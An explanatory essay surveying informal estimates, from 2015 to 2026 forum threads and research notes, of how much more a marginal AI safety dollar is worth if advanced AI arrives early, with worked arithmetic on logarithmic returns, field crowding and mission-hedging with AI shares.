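# How much more an AI safety dollar is worth if advanced AI comes soon: the informal estimates

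## What the estimates compare

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Philanthropists fund a good part of it, including technical research, tests of AI models, policy work and the training of new researchers. Donors don't know when AI will become powerful enough for the danger to be acute, and the date affects what their money can do. If only two years remain, a grant made today might achieve more because few other people will have acted by then, or less because there is little time to hire anyone. Since at least 2015, researchers, grantmakers and writers on internet forums have put rough numbers on the difference. Most of the numbers are informal, some are just a single assumption in a spreadsheet, and they range from below 1 to 100.

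Anyone who runs a grant programme relies on some estimate of this kind, even if they never write it down. It affects the choice between a project that will finish next year and a fellowship whose graduates will become fully productive in 2035, how fast a foundation should spend its endowment, and what the endowment should hold in the meantime. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it is worth most. For an AI safety donor, those assets would be shares in AI developers and chip makers, and the case for holding them depends heavily on a dollar being worth more when AI progress is fast. But in most of the scenarios that *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* covers, hedging looked worse at the margin than borrowing to invest in the portfolio with the best balance of return and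 risk. A simple basket of AI-linked holdings would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress.

### The value ratio

People in the field call a forecast of AI's arrival a timeline. Short timelines are scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon, and long timelines are scenarios in which it arrives late. The value ratio, R, compares what a dollar does in each:

R = (good done by one extra safety dollar if AI arrives at the early date) ÷ (good done by one extra safety dollar if AI arrives at the late date)

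If R = 10, the dollar does ten times as much good if AI comes early, and if R = 0.5, it does half as much. "Good done" usually means a reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, most often AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humanity against humanity's interests.

The dollar in this definition is marginal, meaning that it is added to everything donors, companies and governments will spend anyway in that scenario. By definition, the donor is also equally rich in both scenarios, which matters for anyone who owns AI shares. If the shares rise sharply when AI comes early, the donor has more to give in that scenario and the last dollar buys less. A ratio that included this effect would already depend on how the donor had invested, which is the decision the ratio is meant to inform.

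The spending also has to be of the same kind on both sides. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how impact varies with AI's arrival date, suggests that outreach to school and college students is much less valuable if AI research runs without humans by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. It also suggests that detailed plans for cutting risk with existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 case. So two funders who agree about everything could still give different values of R, one well below 1 for outreach and the other well above 1 for such plans.

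Finally, both dates need an event as well as a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some particular ability, a visible AI takeover, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Safety spending has to take effect before the point of no return. Forethought instead dates its scenarios by when AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development. If the point of no return comes a year or two later, some of the most useful spending could take place after advanced AI has arrived by Forethought's definition.

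### Where a high or low ratio comes from

Much of the argument about R relies on two ideas from the comparison of charitable causes. Neglectedness is how little effort others will put into a problem; the less they put in, the more an extra unit usually adds. Tractability is how much progress a given proportional increase in effort produces. An essay on the blog Multiplier, drawing on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, uses both to argue for a high ratio. If AI comes late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably be paying attention to the problem, and existing lines of work will have had time to produce results. If it comes soon, donors can target their money better because they probably already know which companies and countries will build it, with what general techniques, and under which political leaders.

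An assumption of logarithmic returns turns this into arithmetic. Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount of value, so an extra dollar is worth one over the total. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defends the assumption on grounds of ignorance. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it should rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Write that value as k × ln(x), where x is everything the world will have spent by the time it needs a solution and k is a measure of tractability. An extra dollar then adds k/x, and the value ratio splits into a tractability term and a neglectedness term:

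R = (k early ÷ k late) × (x late ÷ x early)

As an invented example, suppose the world will spend $2 billion on safety before an early arrival of advanced AI and $20 billion before a late one. If tractability is the same in both cases, R is 10.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the result depends heavily on the logarithm. If the worth of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to the square root of total spending, the same tenfold gap would give an R of about 3. If it were inversely proportional to the square, R would be 100. Two people who agree on future budgets could therefore have estimates of R that differ by a factor of about thirty.

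### Total value, and when to give

R compares the value of the next dollar in the two scenarios. The total value of safety work can be higher in the late scenario even when the next dollar is worth more in the early one. Suppose the field had already spent $200 million at the start of the example above. Total spending then doubles 3.3 times to reach $2 billion in the early scenario and 6.6 times to reach $20 billion in the late one. All the new spending together therefore achieves twice as much in the late scenario, although an extra dollar there achieves a tenth as much. It is also a mistake to argue that money must be worth more in the early scenario because the risk is higher. Higher risk increases the amount of danger that all the spending together could remove, but it doesn't determine how much of that danger the next dollar removes.

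Whether to give now or later is also a separate question. R compares the value of a gift made on a fixed date across different arrival dates for AI, whereas a donor deciding whether to wait compares different gift dates under one forecast of AI's arrival, weighing investment returns against the chance of being too late. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models this choice. In the model, donors start with a pot of capital and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, arrives at an unknown date. If there has been too little research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, the donors get to use whatever capital is left.

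If there are even odds of AGI by about 2050, spending under the model's best plan peaks at around 3% of capital a year. If there are even odds within ten years, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still has not appeared. If the odds do not reach even for a century, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

Dickens's model shows that shorter timelines call for faster spending, without assuming a value ratio. Its inputs are the starting capital, the rate of return, and the median and spread of both the arrival date and the cost of adequate research. Dickens also assumed that money can turn into research instantly and at any scale, which removes the most obvious reason why a dollar spent quickly might buy little. A donor who believes R is 10 could still have good reason to wait a year, for instance if much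 better projects were about to start.

### Putting the probability back in

The most damaging confusion is between the value ratio, R, and the probability of short timelines. Forethought separates them by using "leverage" only for the expected impact of a resource if a particular timeline scenario is the true one (this is unrelated to financial leverage). R is the leverage of a marginal dollar in the early scenario divided by its leverage in the late one, so it doesn't depend on how likely the early scenario is.

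To reach a decision, a donor needs both numbers. If the early scenario has probability p and the late one has the rest, the early scenario's share of a dollar's expected value is

pR ÷ (pR + 1 − p)

| Value ratio R | Share if p = 10% | Share if p = 30% | Share if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 81% | 94% |
| 3 | 25% | 56% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | 43% |

With a 30% chance of short timelines, the early scenario holds about 81% of the dollar's expected value at R = 10, 56% at R = 3, 30% at R = 1 and 18% at R = 0.5. The two scenarios count equally when R is (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the chance of short timelines. That is 2.3 for a donor who puts the chance at 30% and 9 for one who puts it at 10%. The less likely a donor thinks early arrival is, the larger R must be before the early scenario should dominate their giving. A donor at 60% would put most of the weight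 on the late scenario only if R were below two-thirds.

Some published figures already include the odds of AI coming early. Cotton-Barratt concluded that extra resources were around three times as valuable for the problem of early AI as for the problem of late AI. That figure is the product of three medians from informal guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: 0.22 for the odds of early against late arrival, 1.5 for how much better people could aim present work at the early problem, and 10 for how much more work the late problem would eventually receive. Without the 0.22, R is 15. Treating the three as R and multiplying by the odds again would count the unlikelihood of early AI twice. The 15 is itself rough, since each of its two factors is based on guesses from five people.

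With more than two scenarios, one still multiplies each weight by its leverage and then rescales so that the total is 100%. The Multiplier essay applies this to four periods. It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects, with 15% of the importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The leverage is 3 for the period before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and one-third for the years after 2036. Multiplying gives 45, 25, 20 and 13, and rescaling gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

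The essay's starting weights are shares of importance, not probabilities that advanced AI arrives in a given period. It puts 15% of the importance before 2029, though it reads Greenblatt's forecast as about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028. The weight is lower because many of the big decisions come after automation. The essay concedes that the threes may be quite wrong.

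### Which years count as short

The 2026 sources define "short" timelines far more strictly than earlier ones did. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt counted anything within twenty years (up to 2035) as soon. In 2021 Dickens used "very short" for a median of ten years (2031). In 2022, until ChatGPT came out that November, people commonly called ten to twenty years short (roughly 2032 to 2042). Of the 2026 sources, the Multiplier essay sets its cutoff at the start of 2029. Forethought's short scenario has full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, and Forethought classes 2035 as medium.

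In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

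News of this kind changes p, but it changes R only if it also changes what a dollar could buy before the date in question or how much everyone else will have spent by then. An old estimate of R is therefore not outdated just because forecasts have shortened, but it applies only to the years its author had in mind. A tenfold ratio between 2031 and some later date is not evidence of a tenfold ratio between 2027 and 2031.

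Converting each estimate to a ratio per decade makes estimates with different dates comparable. If every year of delay in AI's arrival divides the value of a dollar by the same factor, a ratio R between dates d years apart equals R^(10/d) per decade. A tenfold ratio across twenty years is 3.2 per decade, and a tenfold ratio across five years is 100. Cotton-Barratt's ratio of 15 compares scenarios 0–20 and 20–70 years out, whose midpoints are 35 years apart, so it equals 2.2 per decade. A threefold ratio between 2027 and 2035 is about 4 per decade, so it implies a steeper decline in value than Cotton-Barratt's ratio does.

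The conversion is reliable only if the value of a dollar changes by a constant factor each year. Forethought rejects that assumption, placing the peak for funding towards the longer end of a range of two to ten years and the peak for direct work towards the shorter end. If the value of a dollar rises and then falls as arrival moves back, the figure per decade depends on which two dates are compared. Short gaps between dates also magnify small errors. With dates three years apart, a guess of 1.5 becomes 3.9 per decade and a guess of 2 becomes 10.

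## Tenfold and a hundredfold as assumptions in investment spreadsheets

The highest published value ratio, 100, and one of the figures of 10 come from a comment thread about investing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. The commenters needed a value ratio to work out which investments a donor worried about AI should own. None of them gave a reason for choosing 10 or 100.

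### A climate example with a ratio of 10

The post above the thread is Hillebrandt (2018), *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*. It extends an idea that Brigitte Roth Tran had proposed for foundation endowments to other causes and other kinds of donor.

Hillebrandt's example is a climate foundation that has a $1 million endowment and faces two equally likely outcomes, mild or severe warming. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in either case. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, for an average of $35,000. Hillebrandt assumed that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming, so a dollar does ten times as much good if warming is severe. On those assumptions, the diversified portfolio pays for 2,750 years of healthy life on average and the fossil fuel shares pay for 3,050. Choosing the fossil fuel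 shares therefore lowers the foundation's expected income by 30% but buys 11% more years of healthy life on average.

If the ratio were 4 instead of 10, the two portfolios would do equally well, and at 3 the foundation would do better to diversify. Hillebrandt chose 10 as an example and did not derive it.

The post also describes how a ratio like this could fall. As emissions rise, fossil fuel shares and the value of climate spending might rise together until it is too late to do much. After that, the value of spending would fall while the shares kept rising. Some early commenters doubted that the ratio was much above 1 to begin with. One said that a growing industry makes the problem bigger but may also make it so much harder to solve, or so much less neglected, that the value of the next dollar falls. Another asked whether some problems attract more funding as they get worse.

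### The AI version

On 9 July 2021 a commenter, Jonas Vollmer, adapted Hillebrandt's spreadsheet to AI. Vollmer assumed that AI companies return 20% a year for ten years if timelines are short, and less than the global stock market if timelines are long. Averaged over both scenarios, they return no more than the market, since otherwise the donor would just be betting that AI shares are too cheap. Vollmer also assumed that money is 10 times as useful under short timelines as under long ones, and that utility (the good done) is logarithmic in the donor's own money.

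In the model, owning the AI portfolio instead of the market was worth as much to the donor as an extra 2% a year in returns. Vollmer warned that this was a quick estimate, made without thinking carefully about the inputs or testing how much the result changed with them.

Vollmer started from a spreadsheet that already had a tenfold ratio in it, so the 10 may be left over from the climate example. The comment includes no other source for the number and no dates for the two scenarios. The ten years of high returns suggest that short timelines ran to about 2031, but without a date for the late scenario, the 10 can't be converted to a ratio per decade.

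### From a 2% gain to a loss to a 24% gain

Later that month Michael Dickens, who also built the 2021 model of when to give, changed one of Vollmer's inputs. Vollmer had assumed that AI shares would do nearly as well as the market even if AI came late. Dickens objected that a portfolio concentrated in one industry swings more than the market does, and that swings slow down compound growth. A share that rises 30% and then falls 30% has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost 9%. On standard assumptions about how share prices move, the size of the effect is

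compound return = average return − (standard deviation)² ÷ 2

Dickens gave the market a compound return of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%, which makes its average return 6.1%. An AI portfolio with the same average return and a standard deviation of 30% has a compound return of 1.6%. If AI shares still return 20% a year under short timelines, their return under long timelines has to fall from Vollmer's 4.7% to 1.3% to match that compound return.

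With R still at 10, the AI portfolio was now worse than the market by the equivalent of 1.1% a year. Dickens then said that money could plausibly be 100 times as valuable under short timelines. Using 100 instead of 10 made the AI portfolio better than the market by the equivalent of 24% a year, even with the lower returns.

| Assumed value ratio R | AI shares' annual return if AI comes late | Gain from owning AI shares instead of the market |
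|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 2% a year |
| 10 | 1.3% | −1.1% a year |
| 100 | 1.3% | 24% a year |

Most of the discussion that followed was about the returns. Hillebrandt cited a finding that as few as fifty randomly chosen shares provide 90% of the benefit of full diversification. Dickens replied that fifty shares chosen because they track AI are much less diversified than fifty random ones. Vollmer thought that a donor could offset the extra risk by holding fewer shares overall, with about the same result. But the new returns changed the answer by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for the new value ratio. Nobody in the thread questioned that ratio of 100, which Dickens had introduced as an example of how someone could adjust the model to make hedging look better. Dickens was only about 60% confident that the returns calculation was set up correctly.

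### The probability behind the outputs

The comments don't give the model's probability of short timelines, but their figures imply that it was about 2%. If AI shares return 20% in one scenario, 4.7% in the other and 5% on average, the 20% scenario must have a probability of 0.3 ÷ 15.3. The annual gain from owning AI shares, g, is then roughly

g = pR × (ln 1.20 − ln 1.05) − (1 − p) × (ln 1.05 − ln(1 + r))

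where p is the probability of short timelines and r is the return on AI shares if AI comes late. With p at 1.9%, this formula gives gains of 2.3%, −1.0% and 22% for the three rows of the table, which is close to the 2%, −1.1% and 24% that Vollmer and Dickens reported.

It also explains why the last row shows an extra return of 24% a year, which no donor could actually earn. AI shares beat the market by only 15 percentage points even in the scenario where they do best. The formula measures gains by what money is worth under long timelines, so at R = 100 it counts any gains or losses under short timelines a hundred times over. An extra return of only about 8% a year in both scenarios would do the same amount of good.

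With Dickens's lower returns, moving everything into AI shares pays off only if R is above about 14. The threshold is so high because short timelines are very unlikely in the model. The donor loses about 3.4 percentage points of compound return to volatility and is compensated only if AI comes early. If p is 10% and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to 3.6, and if p is 30% it falls to 2.0. So a donor who thinks early arrival fairly likely could justify the AI portfolio with a much smaller ratio than the one that failed to justify it in 2021. These thresholds are probably a bit too low, because if other investors also thought early arrival likely, share prices would already be higher and a further 20% a year would be harder to get.

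All of these figures compare owning only AI shares with owning only the market. On 30 July Dickens added a version that could mix the two. Dickens chose returns and correlations so that a donor with R = 1 would hold only the market, then raised the value of money under short timelines and used software to find the best mix. The result was 91.8% in the market and 8.2% in AI shares. Dickens called the inputs fairly arbitrary and said it was easy to get a higher or lower share. In a model built this way, any R above 1 moves some money into AI shares, so a donor doesn't need a ratio of 10 to justify a small hedge, but the size of R does affect how large the hedge should be.

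Before the exercise, Dickens had suspected that other investments would leave no room for mission hedging. Afterward, Dickens put a 70% chance on the best portfolio containing some mission hedging, a 50% chance on it containing at least 10%, and a 20% chance on it consisting entirely of mission hedging.

### Investment calculations with weaker links

Few other investment calculations have used a ratio as large as 10. One of the commenters from 2018 assumed a much weaker link between an industry's growth and the value of money spent against it, with a donation becoming 2% more valuable when the industry grew by 5%. The commenter also assumed that the industry's shares were equally likely to return 0%, 5% or 10% in a year. On these assumptions, owning the shares is worth only about 0.07% a year more than owning unrelated shares with the same returns, a benefit the commenter considered arguably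 too small to worry about.

These numbers were also guesses, meant to give a sense of scale, and they weren't about AI in particular. But we can use them to see what a modest link implies over ten years. At Vollmer's 20% a year, the value of a donation would rise by 8% a year, or 2.2-fold over the decade. At the market's 5%, it would rise by 2% a year, or 1.2-fold. A donation would then be worth 1.8 times as much in the first scenario as in the second.

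Dickens's later and more careful *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* also drops the jump between two scenarios, and mainly assumes instead that the value of an extra dollar rises steadily with AI progress. It measures progress by industry revenue, machine learning benchmark scores and forecasts of AI timelines, and estimates from these that progress has a standard deviation of 4% to 20%.

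That is enough for a rough check on the spreadsheet. When returns and the value of money move together, the donor gains a bonus equal to their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The bonus is between 0.4% and 1.8% a year if the 4% and 20% are annual figures, the value of money moves one for one with progress, the correlation is 0.3 (the essay's upper figure), and AI shares have the 30% volatility that Dickens gave them. Vollmer's 2% is just above that range, and the 24% is far above it. The check doesn't refute a ratio of 100, because a sudden jump in the value of money near the arrival of advanced AI would not show up in past revenue or benchmark scores, but someone who believes in such a jump has to argue for it separately.

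### Correcting for the donor's own wealth

The 10 in Vollmer's model is a ratio at equal wealth, but a donor who has followed the model's advice won't be equally rich in both scenarios. At 20% a year, $1 million grows to $6.2 million in ten years. At 5% it grows to $1.6 million. Under logarithmic utility, the extra wealth lowers the ratio:

ratio for the last dollar = R × (wealth if AI comes late ÷ wealth if AI comes early)

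With R = 10, this is 10 × 1.6 ÷ 6.2, or about 2.6. Assuming R = 100 gives about 26, and assuming R = 3 gives about 0.8, which means the last dollar would do less good if AI came early.

Hedging is meant to achieve this reduction. If AI shares are fairly priced and utility is logarithmic, a donor does best by being R times as rich under short timelines as under long ones, because the last dollar then does the same amount of good in both scenarios. When R is 10, even a portfolio made up entirely of AI shares falls short in Vollmer's model, making the donor only about four times as rich.

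The size of the correction depends on how well AI shares do, which the people in the thread didn't settle either. Hillebrandt was surprised by how little effect hedging had in Vollmer's model, and thought that AI companies might return far more than 20% a year, perhaps even a hundredfold. A donor whose shares had grown a hundredfold over the ten years would be about 60 times as rich as one who had earned 5% a year, which would reduce an R of 10 to 0.16.

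*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted by a member of the effective altruism (EA) community, points out that donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares may crash in the same circumstances. The post considers the reply that a crash would more likely mean the technology had disappointed, in which case less money would be needed, but rejects it because of the technical evidence. It doesn't give a value ratio. But if AI came early and the shares lost half their value, a donor who had held them as a hedge would have a third as much money as one who had earned 5% a year, and an R of 10 would rise to 33 for that donor's last dollar.

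The short scenario in Vollmer's spreadsheet combines at least two situations that a donor would want to separate. AI arrives early in both, but in one its developers' profits grow for years, and in the other it does serious damage, perhaps before shareholders have gained much. The argument for a high R depends on the danger in the short scenario, while the argument for AI shares depends on the profits. If most of the extra value of money comes from the second situation, using a single R for all early arrivals overstates how well AI shares would hedge against that situation.

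Vollmer's model applies logarithmic utility to the donor's own money, as if nobody else were paying for AI safety. That is reasonable for a foundation that provides most of the field's funding, but not for a small donor. If a donor who provides 1% of all safety money gives 3.8 times as much, and nobody else's contribution changes, the field's total rises by about 3% and an R of 10 falls only to 9.7.

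The correction becomes large again if many donors own the same shares. Dickens thought that effective altruists already tended to hold too much in AI-related companies, mostly because they liked technology companies in general, and he saw this as a reason against further hedging. If half of the field's money were in AI shares, and that half became 3.8 times as large under short timelines, the total would be 2.4 times as large. Correcting for this would lower an R of 10 to about 4, even for a donor who owned no AI shares.

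## Estimates derived from how crowded the field will be

In a September 2022 thread on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, one commenter used a projection of the field's growth to estimate a ratio of about 10 per decade, and another guessed 3 to 5.

They were replying to David Krueger, who had been on the Cambridge faculty for about a year and was comparing academic careers with jobs in industry. Academic work takes a long time to have its effect, because much of it is training other people. In an earlier post, *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger had estimated that an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, against about 3 for someone in industry. He thought that academia would start to look clearly better within 5–10 years, and was pessimistic about the chances of success if AI came sooner than that.

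The 2022 post warned against simply preparing for whichever timelines seem most likely. Krueger suggested that short timelines might be hopeless, and might also be less neglected than people assumed because so many people were already focused on them.

The first commenter to reply argued that neglectedness points the other way. If the field kept growing at its current pace, a world in which AI took 20 years (until 2042) might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as one in which it took 5 (until 2027). Work that helps in the 5-year world could then be 1,000 times as important. The commenter's overall guess was much lower, a penalty on delayed impact of perhaps 10x per decade, which combined a 20x penalty from neglectedness with a 2x gain in tractability. The other commenter, who had independently come to the same disagreement with Krueger, would have guessed 3–5x per decade but didn't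 think 10x was crazy.

### From a growth rate to a value ratio

If total effort grows by a fraction g each year, and an extra unit of work is worth one over the total, the value ratio between arrival dates d years apart is

R = (1 + g)^d

This assumes that a given percentage increase in effort does equal good in both worlds. Each of the thread's figures then implies a growth rate:

| Figure | Ratio per decade | Ratio between the 5-year and 20-year worlds | Annual growth in effort that would produce it |
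|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1,000x in total effort | 100 | 1,000 | 58% |
| 20x per decade from neglectedness | 20 | 89 | 35% |
| 10x per decade overall | 10 | 32 | 26% |
| 3–5x per decade | 3–5 | 5–11 | 12–17% |

The commenter who began with 1,000x didn't explain why they ended up with a neglectedness penalty of 20x per decade, which gives only 89x over the same 15 years. A slowdown in growth would account for most of the gap. If annual effort grew by 58% a year for eleven years and then stayed level, total effort in the 20-year world would be about 80 times that in the 5-year world.

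Some slowdown seems likely, because at 58% a year, annual effort would grow 10,000-fold in twenty years, turning a field of 300 people into one of 3 million. At 35% a year, the same field would reach 120,000 people, and at 26%, it would reach 30,000. Records of funding and staffing can show how fast the field has grown so far, but the argument depends on a forecast to 2042.

Both commenters drew on work by Cotton-Barratt, and one linked to *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. The researchers Cotton-Barratt asked gave a median guess of a tenfold gap in resources, which over 35 years is about 7% growth a year. Even the highest guess, 30 times, implies only 10%. The paper therefore supports the direction of the argument, but its figures imply growth much slower than tenfold per decade.

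The 2015 guesses also varied a lot. Guesses for resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, and guesses for the aiming factor, which is how much better people could aim present work at the early problem, ranged from 0.5 to 3. Multiplying the lowest guesses gives an R of 0.7, and multiplying the highest gives 90. Cotton-Barratt noted that using another person's estimates might reverse the conclusion, and he saw value in better estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a planned project that would have estimated the aiming factor from how well people in the past predicted ways to deal with coming challenges.

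The 2026 sources consider gaps shorter than a decade, so a rate per decade gives smaller ratios over those gaps. Between 2027 and 2035, 10x per decade gives a ratio of 6.3, and 3–5x per decade gives 2.4 to 3.6.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that neglectedness is by definition proportional to one over total resources, so twenty times the resources means a twentieth of the neglectedness for any problem. The argument's substantive assumption is that tractability stays about the same as total resources grow, which is equivalent to assuming logarithmic returns.

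Cotton-Barratt worked out the argument from ignorance in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. The essay's rough test for ignorance is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D. A crude way to represent so much ignorance is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty, a, and a highest, b, and to treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. The chance that total resources of x will be enough is then

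ln(x ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

and one extra unit adds 1 ÷ (x × ln(b ÷ a)) to that chance.

In an invented example, solving AI safety could plausibly cost anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $200 million to $400 million or from $20 billion to $40 billion. Widening the range from three orders of magnitude to six only halves the gain, to 5 points. Differences in how uncertain people are about two problems therefore have much less effect on R than differences in total effort.

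*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same baseline of 10% per doubling and argues that most problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of it in either direction. A difference in tractability could therefore still cancel a 20x neglectedness penalty. But the range covers problems as different as settling Mars and proving theorems, and the tractability of a single problem should change less between two dates.

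The approximation can fail when people know something about D. If solving a problem includes a predictable task that costs 1,000 units, spending less than that can't solve it, however well the rest of the work goes. A reply to the 100x essay gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced and distributed one, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. If making AI safe has a large fixed cost, the first few doublings of effort achieve little directly, and a very short timeline may leave time only for those.

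AI safety is also a collection of problems, and returns across a field might not follow the curve for a single problem. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns across the field should still be roughly logarithmic if the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, every tenfold increase in total effort solves a similar number.

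In one of the essay's simulations, people work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Between 200 and 1,000 units of total effort, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 4, compared with 5 under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this slower decline is an artefact of the model, because it comes from running out of problems, whereas real fields tend to find more questions as they grow. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. A companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), looks for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals, experience curves and past research progress, but established industries and sciences may be poor guides to a field as young as AI safety was in 2022.

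### How hopeless short timelines would have to be

Krueger's claim that short timelines may be hopeless is about tractability, which would have to be much lower in the 5-year world to offset the effect of crowding. If effort grows 20x per decade, the 20-year world has 89 times as much effort as the 5-year world, so R would fall to 1 only if tractability were also 89 times as high in the 20-year world. For example, if doubling effort in the 20-year world raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, R would be 1 only if doubling it in the 5-year world raised the chance by about 0.1 points.

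The commenter who proposed 10x replaced the flat distribution with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to see when an extra unit of work could become more valuable as the total grows. This happens only if people know the difficulty very precisely or if the chance of success is far below 1%. This is roughly correct for a bell curve. The chance of success has to be below about 1% if the standard deviation is a factor of ten, and below about two in a million if it is a factor of 100.

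But if the standard deviation is a factor of three, the threshold is 14%, and many people who worry about AI would put the chance of success on a very short timeline below that. So the argument depends on people being unsure of the difficulty by a factor of ten or more, and models of research success that assume less uncertainty can lead to the opposite conclusion.

The commenter didn't derive the 2x gain in tractability, but the same curve gives one way to interpret it. With a standard deviation of a factor of 100, tractability doubles if a twentyfold increase in effort raises the chance of success from 8% to 23%. Those odds seem reasonable for someone who is pessimistic about short timelines but doesn't think them hopeless.

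### Work that brings in more workers

In the estimate so far, a unit of work today adds only one unit to the eventual total. But the commenter acknowledged that actions have more knock-on effects over twenty years than over five, and that very effective field-building (recruiting and training people) could sometimes outweigh the neglectedness penalty.

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper models the extreme case, in which the field grows because of the attention and work it has already attracted. Anyone who raises the total work done so far by 1% also raises the total at every later date by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so future crowding has no effect on R, and the only remaining factor is the work already done on each problem. The researchers' median guess was that the late problem had received 3 times as much work as the early one, so R falls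 from 15 to 3. After including the odds of early AI, Cotton-Barratt found that work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expects the truth to lie between the two models, partly because no field grows exponentially forever.

A threefold difference in past work may also have disappeared since 2015. If Krueger was right that people had come to focus on short timelines, R in the growth model could have been 1 or less by 2022.

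Krueger's own figures for mentoring allow a more direct comparison. At 10x per decade, work that starts five years from now is worth about a third as much as work today. Year for year, the 10 researchers an academic trains in that time are worth about three researchers working now, and the 3 trained by someone in industry are worth about one. This strongly favours academia, but its advantage over one person's own research disappears if two-thirds of the academic's students would have entered the field anyway. One respondent to *AI x-risk reduction* doubted that mentoring was the main way to grow the field, arguing that good research attracts more people by opening up new questions and that students can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes.

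Training also takes time, and the researchers will be too late if AI arrives before they are ready. The 10x estimate excludes this risk because it combines only neglectedness and tractability, so it can serve as an estimate of R per decade. For someone choosing between work that has its effect now and work that has its effect in ten years, a 50% chance of AI arriving before then would double the penalty to 20x.

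Most grants fund both direct work and field-building. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Such a grant keeps some of its value in the 20-year world, so its R is lower than the crowding argument suggests.

### Whose effort counts

Krueger judged neglectedness by the share of current work aimed at short timelines, while the commenters judged it by the total work that will have been done by the time AI arrives. The share matters less. If only half of the work over the next five years would be useful in the 5-year world, redirecting all of it to that world would double the relevant total and halve R, reducing a ratio of 32 to 16.

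Growth in effort counts only if the new work could replace the donor's own. Cotton-Barratt's model weights resources by relevance, and if AI comes late, much of the extra effort may come from companies, governments and academics working on neighbouring problems. Suppose total effort is 32 times as large in the 20-year world as in the 5-year world, but the additional work is only a fifth as relevant. Relevant effort is then 7.2 times as large, which is growth of 3.7 times per decade. This discount for relevance is enough to reduce the 10x estimate to the 3–5x one.

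AI systems may also do safety research themselves, which could make some earlier research unnecessary. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that, if returns are logarithmic, people should do half as much work on a topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken in this way as on an equally important topic with no such chance. At a 90% chance they should do a tenth as much, though Ord thought it hard to be that confident. Ord concluded that the effect should influence which topics people choose at the margin but not rule any out.

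The crowding argument is weaker if AI systems would do this work before human decisions stop mattering, because the 5-year world would then be less empty than it looks. If human effort is 1 unit in the 5-year world and 32 in the 20-year world, and AI systems add 10 useful units in each, R falls from 32 to 42 ÷ 11, or 3.8. If they add 100 units, it falls to 1.3. The 2022 commenters projected the growth of a human community and didn't include work done by AI systems. The higher ratio would still apply to work that AI systems can't do, or that people couldn't trust them to do.

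### From work to money

The thread was about careers, and its figures are for work. A ratio for money also depends on how much work a dollar buys:

R for money = R for work × (work per dollar if AI comes early ÷ work per dollar if AI comes late)

If there is no time in the early world to train people or set up organisations, an extra dollar might buy only a third as much useful work. A ratio of 32 for work would then become about 11 for money. Extra money can also buy little useful work in very neglected fields, even without a deadline. A commenter on the 100x essay studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so donors had nowhere to send money.

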